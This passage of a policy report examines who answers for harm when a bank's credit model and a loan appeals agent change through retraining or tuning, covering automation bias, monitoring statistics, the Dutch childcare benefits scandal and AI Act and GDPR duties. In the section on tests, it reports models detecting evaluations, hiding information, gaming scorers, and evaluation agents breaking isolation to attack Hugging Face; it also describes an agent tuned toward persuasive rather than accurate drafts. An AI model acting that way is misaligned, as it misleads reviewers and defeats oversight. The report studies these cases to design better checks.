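They also don't dispute that tuning on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products tuned on feedback from users rather than hired raters, and OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o fits that description. The invented bank's reviewers are the users of the appeals agent, so the loan case resembles the situation both sides accept as risky.

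### A thousand appeals

Round numbers, which differ from the acceptance rates used earlier, can illustrate the effect on the loan case. Suppose that reviewers accept 800 of every 1,000 recommendations before tuning, and that 90% of those are right. After tuning they accept 950, of which 85% are right. Suppose also that 10% of the recommendations they reject are right, both before and after tuning.

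| Per 1,000 appeals | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 720 | about 808 |
| Accepted but wrong | 80 | about 143 |
| Rejected and wrong | 180 | 45 |
| Rejected but right | 20 | 5 |
| Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 69% | 24% |
| Wrong final decisions | 100 | about 148 |

The acceptance rate has improved from 80% to 95%, and the agent now makes about 813 right recommendations instead of 740. But the bank's decisions have become worse, because reviewers now catch far fewer of the agent's mistakes. The number of errors that pass review has risen from 80 to about 143.

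A bank that published only the first two rows could argue that tuning had helped, since reviewers accept more correct drafts than before. It might be right. If 100 of the 200 drafts that reviewers rejected before tuning were correct, the bank was making 180 wrong decisions per 1,000 appeals, and the tuned agent is an improvement. The investigator can't tell whether tuning helped without checking a sample of the rejected drafts as well as the accepted ones.

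### How far people rely on automated advice

Reviewers may also accept wrong drafts even when the agent wasn't tuned on their approval. Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system didn't flag (errors of omission).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Many office systems require this extra effort. If a reviewer at the bank can accept a draft with one click but must write three paragraphs to reject it, the bank should expect more wrong drafts to pass.

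Written explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased it, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A draft that cites the line of the payslip it is based on is easy to check, unlike one that refers to "overall affordability".

The evidence from courts is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), which reviews studies of judges who use risk scores, finds no sign of over-reliance and cites evidence that the scores' influence fell over time. But falling influence doesn't prove good oversight, because a judge who ignores a score also ignores it when it is right. Unlike those scores, the appeals agent also learns from the reactions of the people who read its drafts. If a reviewer grows sceptical of one style of draft, the next round of tuning may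 change that style.

### Models that recognise tests or exploit the scoring

The other half of the assumption concerns tests before and during deployment. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes models' growing ability to detect when they are being tested as a challenge to a basic tool of AI governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

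OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, measured part of this problem in a study published in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as hiding relevant information. Across a range of tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Both models are old by now, and these figures don't measure how current ones behave.

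METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and warned that they weren't robust. Such measurements are hard to interpret when a model raises its score without doing the task. The evaluator has to decide whether to count that run as a success, a failure or neither, and the result can depend heavily on the choice.

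In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

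This was a single incident, so it can't be used to estimate how often other systems would cause similar harm. It does show that behaviour directed at a test's scoring can harm an organisation outside the test. The timing also matters for oversight, because OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source only after the victim had gone public.

### From laboratory tests to decisions about people

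None of this evidence comes from decisions about loans or benefits. The models in the recent cases were among the most capable of their time, and they used many tools on long programming or security tasks. An appeals agent that reads one file and writes one page has far less opportunity to do anything unexpected.

A conventional credit model can't detect that it is being tested. Version 7 applies the same calculation to the same inputs whether an auditor or an employee runs it. If its test results differ from its live results, the investigator should check whether the data or the surrounding software differed, or whether the vendor supplied a different version for the test.

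The appeals agent is more likely to behave differently when tested because it runs on a language model. Test files might look different from real appeals, with neater documents or invented names, and the agent's drafts could differ as a result. The applicant needs the drafts to be equally good when no auditor is involved, and the bank can measure this without showing that the agent "knows" about the test.

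The laboratory findings therefore give an investigator good reason to ask for live results, but not to assume that a particular agent behaves worse in live use than in testing. A bank that compared its agent's test and live results and found no gap would have addressed that concern.

### Reviewing random cases without the draft

The most useful check is a second review of randomly chosen appeals by people who see the applicant's file but not the agent's draft or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include both accepted and rejected recommendations. The bank can then compare the two reviews to produce its own version of the table of 1,000 appeals.

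To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% among accepted drafts, the bank needs about 700 accepted drafts from each period. With 200 from each, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 6 points. Reviewing 700 files a second time, at 15 minutes each, takes 175 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. A bank with a few hundred appeals a month would have to combine several months of appeals.

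Second reviewers make mistakes too, so two of them can decide the same file independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The bank must also not use their judgements to tune the agent. Otherwise the agent would adapt to the second reviewers as well, and the check would no longer be independent.

A cheaper version uses the ordinary reviewers, who record their own view before they see the draft. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The recorded views also show how often a wrong output overturns a judgement that was right at first, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes as a measure of automation bias. Suppose that in 50 appeals the reviewer was right at first and the draft was wrong. If the reviewer switched to the draft's answer in 15 of them, the draft overturned 30% of those correct judgements.

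### Comparing test results with live results

Suppose the supplier reports that the agent was right on 460 of 500 test appeals, or 92%, while blind review of live cases finds it was right on only 82%. The live appeals may be harder. The investigator can check whether this explains the gap by putting the same 500 test files through the bank's live process, in the same format as real appeals and without sending any letters.

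If the agent is right on about 460 again, the difference lies in the files. If it is right on only 410, the setting matters, because chance would explain a gap of about 4 points but not 10. That result still wouldn't prove that the agent recognises tests, because the live version may have different instructions or stored memory, or lack a document. The investigator can switch these one at a time until the gap closes.

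The comparison can also be reversed by running real, closed appeals through the supplier's test set-up to see whether the agent does better there than it did in the bank. If the supplier refuses both comparisons, its 92% remains a claim about test files only.

### Giving reviewers time and authority to disagree

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight primarily as a problem of organisation rather than screen design. Overseers need to know that they are allowed to override the system, and their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. They also need to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system must not harm their careers, as it can when managers judge them by how many files they close.

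An investigator can check most of this from records. The bank should know how many minutes each reviewer spent per file and how often each one rejected a draft. If reviewers who reject many drafts miss their targets and receive worse appraisals, they have formal authority to reject drafts but little practical freedom to use it.

The bank can also plant drafts that each contain a known mistake. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, their catch rate is about 40%, give or take 14 points. A rate that low would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight, even if every reviewer had completed the training. The bank also needs a safeguard to ensure that planted drafts are never sent to applicants when reviewers miss the mistake.

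### Criticism of relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, doubts that such repairs are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

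In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that overseers who lack training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they create a false sense of legitimacy. They also write that overseers often have no clear guidelines on when to override a system.

One reply is that the evidence is mixed, as the studies of judges show. Another is that a reviewer does more than catch the system's errors, because the refused applicant can tell the reviewer facts the credit model never received. Removing human review because it often fails would deny her that chance.

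Green's own proposal answers much of this objection. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review. He wrote about government, but the requirement for evidence suits a private bank equally well. The bank would need evidence such as the figures from blind reviews and planted drafts. Article 14 arguably supports this requirement already, since it says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", though no court has said what a provider must prove.

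The legal scholar Melanie Fink, who has written on Article 14, is concerned that a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation, as the most visible person in the process, may absorb blame for a fault in the system's design or tuning. This can be unfair because, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains, an operator may remain responsible for the final decision even though the system shaped the attention and confidence that went into it.

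The Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, and the bank has to choose, train and support its reviewers. Those duties determine who is responsible to regulators, but a bank can still discipline a reviewer after a complaint and present the matter as closed. An investigator who finds that a reviewer was misled should record the workload, the information on the screen and whether the bank had told the reviewer that it tuned the agent on acceptance. If the reviewer had four minutes per file and didn't know about the tuning, the report should criticise how the bank set up the job before it criticises the reviewer's care.

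## Detecting harm that shows only across many decisions

Suppose the bank used to approve 60% of its 300 monthly applicants over 65, and a new version of its credit model approves 55%. The bank now refuses 135 a month instead of 120. The extra refusals are borderline cases, so each refusal has a reason that a reviewer would accept, such as a modest pension or a short recent credit record. The reviewer could not tell from the 135 files which 15 people the old version would have approved.

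Retraining can't easily correct the mistake because those 15 people leave no repayment records. The bank's overall refusal rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points, so it wouldn't reveal the change, and neither would an applicant's own data. Somebody with access to many decisions therefore has to look for the pattern.

### When each instrument looks, and who sees the result

Legislators have created several instruments for this purpose.

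| Instrument | When it happens | Who sees the result | Does a changed model trigger a new one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Before the deployer first uses the system | The supervising authority. Public bodies also register a summary | Only an update, if the deployer considers that part of the assessment is out of date |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (Canada) | Before a federal department starts using the system | The public | An update on a schedule, and when the system's function or scope changes |
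| Post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72) | Throughout the system's life | The provider, and authorities on request | No new one is needed, because monitoring covers every version |
| Serious incident report (AI Act, Article 73) | Usually within 15 days of learning of the incident | The authority, which informs bodies that protect fundamental rights | No. Harm triggers the report |
| Bias audit (New York City) | Every year | The public, in summary | No |

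Article 27 exempts most private firms but covers lenders that score individuals, so the invented bank would have to do an assessment once the duty applies in December 2027. The bank would describe how it uses the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, what harm they risk and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must update the assessment when any of these elements changes. A version of the model that refuses more older applicants changes the risk of harm, but the bank won't know that the assessment needs updating until it detects the harm.

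Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want to make impact assessments compulsory for UK government systems, either during design or before an agency buys one. An assessment at that stage could stop an agency from buying a bad system, but it can't reveal harm that begins with a later version. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises risk-based regulation as a whole for assuming that officials can list harms in advance. He expects firms to adapt to the risk categories, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere, and he recommends simulating a rule's effects before adopting it. His white paper is conceptual and offers no data. His criticism also applies more to Article 27 than to Article 72, which requires the provider to keep monitoring the system.

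Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a published questionnaire, so a journalist or a charity can compare a department's promises with its conduct. Departments must update it when a system's function or scope changes, but retraining on new data changes neither, so a department could retrain monthly and wait for the next scheduled review. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making also requires departments to monitor outcomes, which is more likely to reveal the effects of retraining.

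Article 72 comes closest to what the loan case needs, because the provider's monitoring can include data from deployers and must check that the system still complies. But the article doesn't say how often to test, which groups to compare or how small a change the tests should detect. So a vendor that compares only overall accuracy each month could argue that it has a monitoring system.

Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify. The provider must report once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This suits sudden failures, but when the harm is a gradual statistical shift, the provider may see nothing it would recognise as an incident for months.

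### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used in hiring and promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if they have ensured that a bias audit took place and have given the required notices. An independent auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group and divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio.

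*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. An equivalent law for lending would therefore miss bias against the bank's applicants over 65. An auditor is also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a group slightly smaller than the applicants over 65 might not be counted at all.

A yearly audit can also miss a recent change because it averages results over the whole year. If a tool selects 60% of a group for the first nine months and 50% for the last three, the yearly rate is 57.5%. A tool retrained monthly would go through about twelve versions between audits.

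Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. A tool can therefore become subject to the law because recruiters have started to trust it more, even if nobody has changed the software.

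In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective". According to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. None of these was an established breach, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial.

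The department had received two complaints, and the city had correctly routed 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how well employers complied. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings and say the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

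### Too few decisions for each version

Better enforcement wouldn't solve a statistical problem that affects every monitor of a small group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an approval rate at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed from each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The first constant sets the 5% level and the second sets the 80% chance. For a fall from 60% to 55%, the formula gives about 1,530 decisions from each period. If 300 people over 65 apply each month, the bank needs about five months of decisions from before the fall and five months from after it. The vendor has changed the model about five times in each of those periods. By the end, the bank has refused about 75 people whom it would previously have approved.

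Comparing one month with the next would detect the fall only about 24% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the approval rate would have to drop by about 11 points in a single month. A rise in refusals from 24% to 40%, like the one found earlier by running versions 1 and 10 on the same files, is large enough to detect this way, but a loop that lowers the group's approval rate by 2 points with each version has too small an effect.

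Testing more often also increases the chance of a false alarm. If the bank runs twelve monthly tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. The chance is higher if it also tests several age groups. A bank that dismissed an alarm as noise might therefore have acted reasonably, provided it then ran a more precise test.

### Pooling, fixed cases and slower retraining

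The simplest remedy is to pool the decisions of several versions, which gives the bank enough data but hides differences between versions. An average approval rate of 55% over five months could mean that all five versions approved 55% of older applicants. It could also mean that four approved 60% and the fifth approved 35%, in which case the most recent version needs urgent attention. A pooled result can show that the vendor's retraining process harmed the group, but not which version caused the harm.

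The vendor could instead pool decisions across its customers. If five banks each have 300 older applicants a month, the vendor collects 1,500 decisions in one month, nearly enough for a single version. Because the banks may have different cut-offs and applicants, the vendor would have to compare each bank with its own past before combining the results. A single bank can't do this, which is a good reason for Article 72 to place the duty on the provider.

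Running each version on the same stored files requires far fewer cases than comparing live decisions. Suppose the vendor keeps 300 past applications from people over 65 and runs every new version on them before release. The new version refuses 20 people whom the old one approved and approves 5 whom the old one refused, so approvals fall by 15, or 5 percentage points. If files were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. At these rates of switching, the vendor needs about 260 files for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, compared with 3,060 live decisions. If the versions disagree more often but approvals fall by the same amount, say with 50 new refusals and 35 new approvals, the vendor needs about 890 files.

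Fixed cases also have limits. Because they date from an earlier period, an auditor can't use them to detect that today's applicants differ from those of two years ago. They also leave out whatever the bank's staff do after the model produces a score. A vendor that knows the files can adjust each version of the model until it passes, which is a strategic response to the test. An auditor can reduce these problems by replacing some of the files every few months and keeping others secret from the vendor.

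With less frequent retraining, each version makes more decisions. Quarterly retraining yields 900 older applicants per version, which is still too few, while retraining every six months yields 1,800. However, a bad version also stays in use for longer, and a good one becomes outdated. A feedback loop would also continue, in fewer but possibly larger steps.

The invented bank should use fixed cases to decide whether to release a version, and pooled live decisions to check that the fixed cases still resemble real cases. Slower retraining makes sense mainly when the two sets of results conflict and nobody knows why, or when the vendor can't run old versions for comparison.

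### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The best-documented case of a learning system that selected people by group comes from the Netherlands. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households in advance and reclaims any excess later. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the office's "risk classification model" in its 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office had used the model since 2013 to choose applications for manual checks.

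The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new examples. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The model turned the points into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones.

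Each month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The office also gave a somewhat different account, in which staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and added the highest-scoring ones below that. Caseworkers couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. A selected family could have its payment delayed and was often asked for documents.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though the office's director said that this alone was never enough for a high score. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists second nationality among the indicators, but the authority found that the model used nationality only to separate Dutch from non-Dutch applicants. According to NL Times, the tax authority admitted that it had also given people with low incomes higher risk scores since at least March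 2016.

The eight scorecards the authority obtained run from March 2016 to April 2019. For the first three years, the evidence that the model used nationality is the tax authority's own statement. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in a letter that the model stopped using nationality in October 2018 and that the office removed the indicator in April 2019.

The model's design allowed a feedback loop. If staff checked more non-Dutch applicants, they would find more of those applicants' mistakes, and these could become new training examples. According to a press report republished by the AI Incident Database, being on a separate fraud blacklist also raised the childcare risk score. Both are reasons to suspect a loop, but they don't measure one. The nationality indicator would have been discriminatory even in a model that did not learn from data.

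### What the authorities found and how they responded

The inquiry began with a tip in April 2017, not with a parent exercising a data protection right. In July 2017 the tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and didn't use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this statement had been wrong or incomplete. Documents the office had sent to the National Ombudsman for a different inquiry showed that its system still contained the second nationalities. In January 2020 the system still held them for 110,000 Dutch citizens, including 3,400 who had applied for childcare benefit.

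The authority's report of July 2020 found three unlawful practices:

- keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which the office didn't need
- using nationality in the risk model, although a less intrusive method was available
- using nationality to search for organised fraud.

It judged the second and third discriminatory as well. For many foreign applicants, the right to benefit depended on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that and used only nationality.

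In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the authority's chairman as saying that unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*, the authority considered the breach so severe that it set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach.

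In April 2022 the Dutch tax office received a second fine, of €3.7 million, for the fraud blacklist, not the risk model. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on the list. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a summary from the EU's board of data protection authorities, lists breaches including inaccurate data, excessive storage and poor security.

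A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each.

### The model's part and the policy's part

The model selected people for checks, but rules and officials determined what happened next. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead the tax authority to reclaim a family's entire benefit. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

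Officials also selected people for investigation without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In 2014 the office abruptly stopped payments to hundreds of families because of alleged signs of fraud. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that only 27 of these stops were justified.

A rough calculation supports separating the two. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected fewer than 9,000 between April 2013 and July 2020. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The model may have selected more than 9,000 applications if staff checked every score above 0.8, and the parents who came forward may not all have suffered the same treatment. Even so, the model alone is unlikely to account for most of the cases.

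A family that the model wrongly selected would usually have faced a delay and some paperwork if the recovery rules had not been so harsh. Those rules would still have ruined families for small mistakes without the model, though chance might have spread the checks more evenly. The model made the risk of being checked discriminatory. Amnesty International says its report covers one part of the scandal and doesn't attribute all the harm to the model. The model plainly used nationality as a risk factor, since it added points for not being Dutch, although the Dutch government disputed that asking about Dutch citizenship amounted to this.

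An investigator in the loan case should also separate the model's effects from those of the bank's policies. If version 10 refuses more older applicants, the investigator should examine the model. If the bank also gives them only a week to appeal, retraining the model won't fix that policy.

### Collective complaints and audits by regulators

Individual complaints suit serious harm to a few people better than harm to many, so the think tank Chatham House recommends also letting groups or their representatives complain about a whole system. EU law partly provides for this. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. The AI Act allows any person or organisation to complain to the supervising authority.

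Sometimes one person's case is enough to expose discrimination. In March 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled that a lender had discriminated by refusing credit on the basis of statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language, age and area of residence. The tribunal prohibited the method, which protected later applicants too. One case was enough because the criteria themselves were objectionable. In the loan case, by contrast, version 10 may use the same inputs as version 7 and differ only in its results, and no one could detect that difference from a single file.

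In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a system that predicted benefit and tax fraud. The government had refused to disclose how it used people's data, and the court ruled against the legislation behind the whole system. Such a challenge doesn't require proof that any particular risk score was wrong.

But a collective complaint doesn't by itself give the complainants any data. A charity for older people could gather 40 refusal letters and still not know how many older applicants the bank approved. The letters would also come only from people who chose to share them, so they would not be a fair sample. The complaint is most useful for persuading an authority to order the bank to run both versions on the same files.

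An authority can demand those files, and one audit covers everybody. Suppose an audit of the invented bank costs €60,000 and stops a practice that wrongly refuses 180 older applicants a year. That is about €333 per applicant in the first year. If each applicant instead paid an expert €2,000 to examine the model, the total would be €360,000, and each expert would probably see only one file.

Authorities can also fail to look for such harm. The Dutch authority took more than three years from the first tip to its report, and IAPP notes that the authority complained of too few staff when it condemned the model. New York's department, which had the power to enforce its law, found one problem where the state's auditors found 17. An authority that audited a random sample of lenders each year would depend less on complaints, but it would need staff who can rerun a model.

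Auditors checking for discrimination also need to know who belongs to which group. The bank can check for age discrimination using the dates of birth it already has. Ethnic discrimination is harder to check because the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity and many people don't want a lender to record it. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that the benefits office held no information on citizens' ethnicity or origin. The office therefore couldn't have measured directly whether its model selected people from ethnic minorities more often, even though it stored nationality data that it had no right to keep.

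The AI Act allows providers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. It would be safer for a national statistics office to match a bank's decisions with its own population records and return only totals for each group. The bank could then learn, for example, that it refuses 12% more applicants from one group without learning who belongs to it. The office would have to leave very small groups out of the results, because a total based on three people could identify them.

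Some want to stop these uses of algorithms instead of measuring their harm. Amnesty International called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to halt large-scale data-driven profiling for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Freezing a model would make it much easier to audit, since every decision would count towards the same 1,530. But the nationality indicator would have caused harm in a frozen model too, so a ban on learning wouldn't remove the need to compare results between groups.

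## Deciding which organisation answers for the change

An investigator can run versions 7 and 10 of the invented credit model on the same files and show that the newer version refuses more applicants over 65. That doesn't settle whether the bank or the vendor must answer for the increase. Each can blame the other, because the vendor built the model and the bank chose to use it. If the appeals agent changed through its own tuning, everyone involved may say that nobody decided to make the change.

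### Five questions about each cause

The investigator can ask the same questions about every cause of the change:

1. Who chose the objective, meaning the result that the training or the settings reward?
2. Who could foresee this kind of failure?
3. Who could detect it once it began?
4. Who could stop it?
5. Who gained from it?

More than one organisation may be accountable for the change. The bank can owe the applicant a full explanation while the vendor owes a regulator an explanation of the same version of the system.

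An organisation that chose the objective, or could have detected or stopped the failure, should have to explain what it did. It is at fault only if it could also have foreseen this kind of failure and done something about it. Profiting doesn't prove fault, because organisations also profit from good decisions. But it is a reason to ask an organisation to bear the cost, and it may explain why nobody checked for a failure.

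The test must be whether an organisation could have foreseen the kind of failure, since nobody could have predicted one wrong draft in June. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law, which makes one party answer for another that acts on its behalf. That party can be liable for how it selected, trained and supervised its agent, but only if the harm was foreseeable. The article argues that this limit may not suit AI agents, whose behaviour can be highly unpredictable. The limit causes less trouble if the investigator asks whether the organisation could have foreseen that an agent rewarded for having its work accepted might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

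Almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards. The investigator should therefore list the evidence that was available on the day of the change, such as published research, the supplier's own tests and complaints from other customers. An organisation that could easily have checked and didn't should count as able to detect the failure, because otherwise any organisation could avoid responsibility by not testing.

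### Three versions of the loan case

Suppose the investigator finds one of three causes. In the retraining case, the vendor's monthly retraining raised the refusal rate for applicants over 65 from 25% to 40%. In the threshold case, the model stayed the same, but the bank raised the score needed for approval. In the tuning case, reviewers' approvals gradually changed the appeals agent. That agent comes from a separate supplier, which switches tuning on by default.

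| Question | Retraining case | Threshold case | Tuning case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | Vendor | Bank | Supplier. The bank left the tuning on |
| Who could foresee this kind of failure? | Vendor, and the bank if it knew that its interest rates affected defaults | Bank | Supplier, and the bank if it knew what the tuning rewarded |
| Who could detect it? | Vendor before release, bank after some months | Bank, before the change | Bank |
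| Who could stop it? | Vendor, and the bank if it could keep the old version | Bank | Supplier and bank |
| Who gained? | Vendor from its fees, bank if defaults fell | Bank, if defaults fell | Bank from faster reviews, supplier from a better sales figure |

In the retraining case, the vendor is the most responsible because it could have tested each version on a few hundred stored applications before release. The bank may share the responsibility if it used the score to set interest rates and so caused some of the defaults. To estimate the bank's share, the vendor could build another version 10 that predicts each applicant's risk at the rates the bank charged before it used the score. If that version refuses 34% of older applicants, the bank's pricing accounts for about 6 of the 15 points. The split is approximate because retraining and pricing affect each other.

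The threshold case is the easiest to decide. Suppose the bank raised the cut-off from 600 to 620. In its own March files, 9% of all applicants (900 of 10,000) scored between those figures, compared with 15% of applicants over 65 (45 of 300). A bank employee could have found this difference in an afternoon. The vendor has something to explain only if it recommended the new cut-off, or knew that the score was less reliable for older people in that range and didn't say so.

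In the tuning case, nobody intended or noticed the change. The supplier had reason to foresee it, because OpenAI had publicly linked users' ratings to flattery in May 2025. But the supplier saw only whether reviewers accepted the drafts, and a rising acceptance rate looked like success. Only the bank could check whether the drafts were right, because it had the applicants' files.

In the earlier example, reviewers rejected 200 of every 1,000 drafts before tuning and 50 afterwards. If each rejected draft takes half an hour to rewrite, the tuning saved the bank 75 hours per 1,000 appeals, while its reviewers missed about 63 more wrong recommendations. The saving gave managers little reason to question the figures.

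The supplier should therefore answer for rewarding acceptance, and the bank should answer for failing to check accuracy and for each appeal it decided wrongly. The reviewers did not choose the reward or their workload, and they may not have known that their approvals trained the agent.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Suppose, as before, that the vendor first supplied its model in 2028, so the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The provider must make sure the system meets the technical requirements, assess it, monitor it, and correct or withdraw it if it stops complying. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use.

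The Act also divides responsibility for data. The provider must govern the data the system learns from, while the deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Input data, such as an applicant's income, are what the system uses to produce an output. Reviewers' approvals are training data, so the agent's supplier is responsible for their quality, even though it depends on how much time the bank gives its reviewers.

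The supplier could have required the bank to report how many minutes reviewers spent on each file. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, parties that supply services or components for purposes such as model retraining should give the provider the necessary information under a written agreement. A bank that supplies ratings is arguably such a party.

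In the threshold case, a cut-off outside the range the vendor assessed could make the bank the provider. Under the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the vendor then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of the copies it supplies to other banks. The investigator needs the exact date of the change, because that is when the bank replaced the vendor as provider.

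An agent may be built on another company's general-purpose model. Nannini and colleagues point out that there are then two things to regulate, the model and the agent, with duties for the provider of each and for the deployer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for a US product liability bill, argues that the developers of the most powerful models control the models' design, training data and safety mechanisms but shift liability downstream. This complaint is fair when a fault in the model itself causes harm. In the tuning case, the agent's supplier added the tuning, so the model's developer has much less to explain.

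### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

The GDPR instead divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The controller must honour the affected person's rights to access, explanation and human intervention. The processor has narrower duties, such as keeping the data secure and helping the controller respond to requests.

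These roles depend on what each organisation actually does, and they can differ for each use of the data. A vendor that scores applicants only for the bank is a processor. If it also uses five banks' repayment records to improve a product it sells to all of them, it becomes a controller for that training because it is pursuing its own purpose. The same would apply to the appeals agent's supplier if it used one bank's appeals and ratings to improve the agent for other banks.

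Two organisations that jointly decide why and how to use data are joint controllers. The applicant can exercise her rights against either, whatever they have agreed between themselves. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that joint controllers aren't necessarily equally responsible, because they may take part at different stages and to different degrees.

Employees who handle data as their employer instructs aren't controllers. The reviewer who approved a wrong draft therefore doesn't owe the applicant an explanation under the GDPR, but the bank does.

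### Where the two divisions disagree

The AI Act assigns duties mainly according to who supplied or changed a system, while the GDPR assigns them according to who decides how to use data. Different organisations can therefore be responsible for the same event under the two laws.

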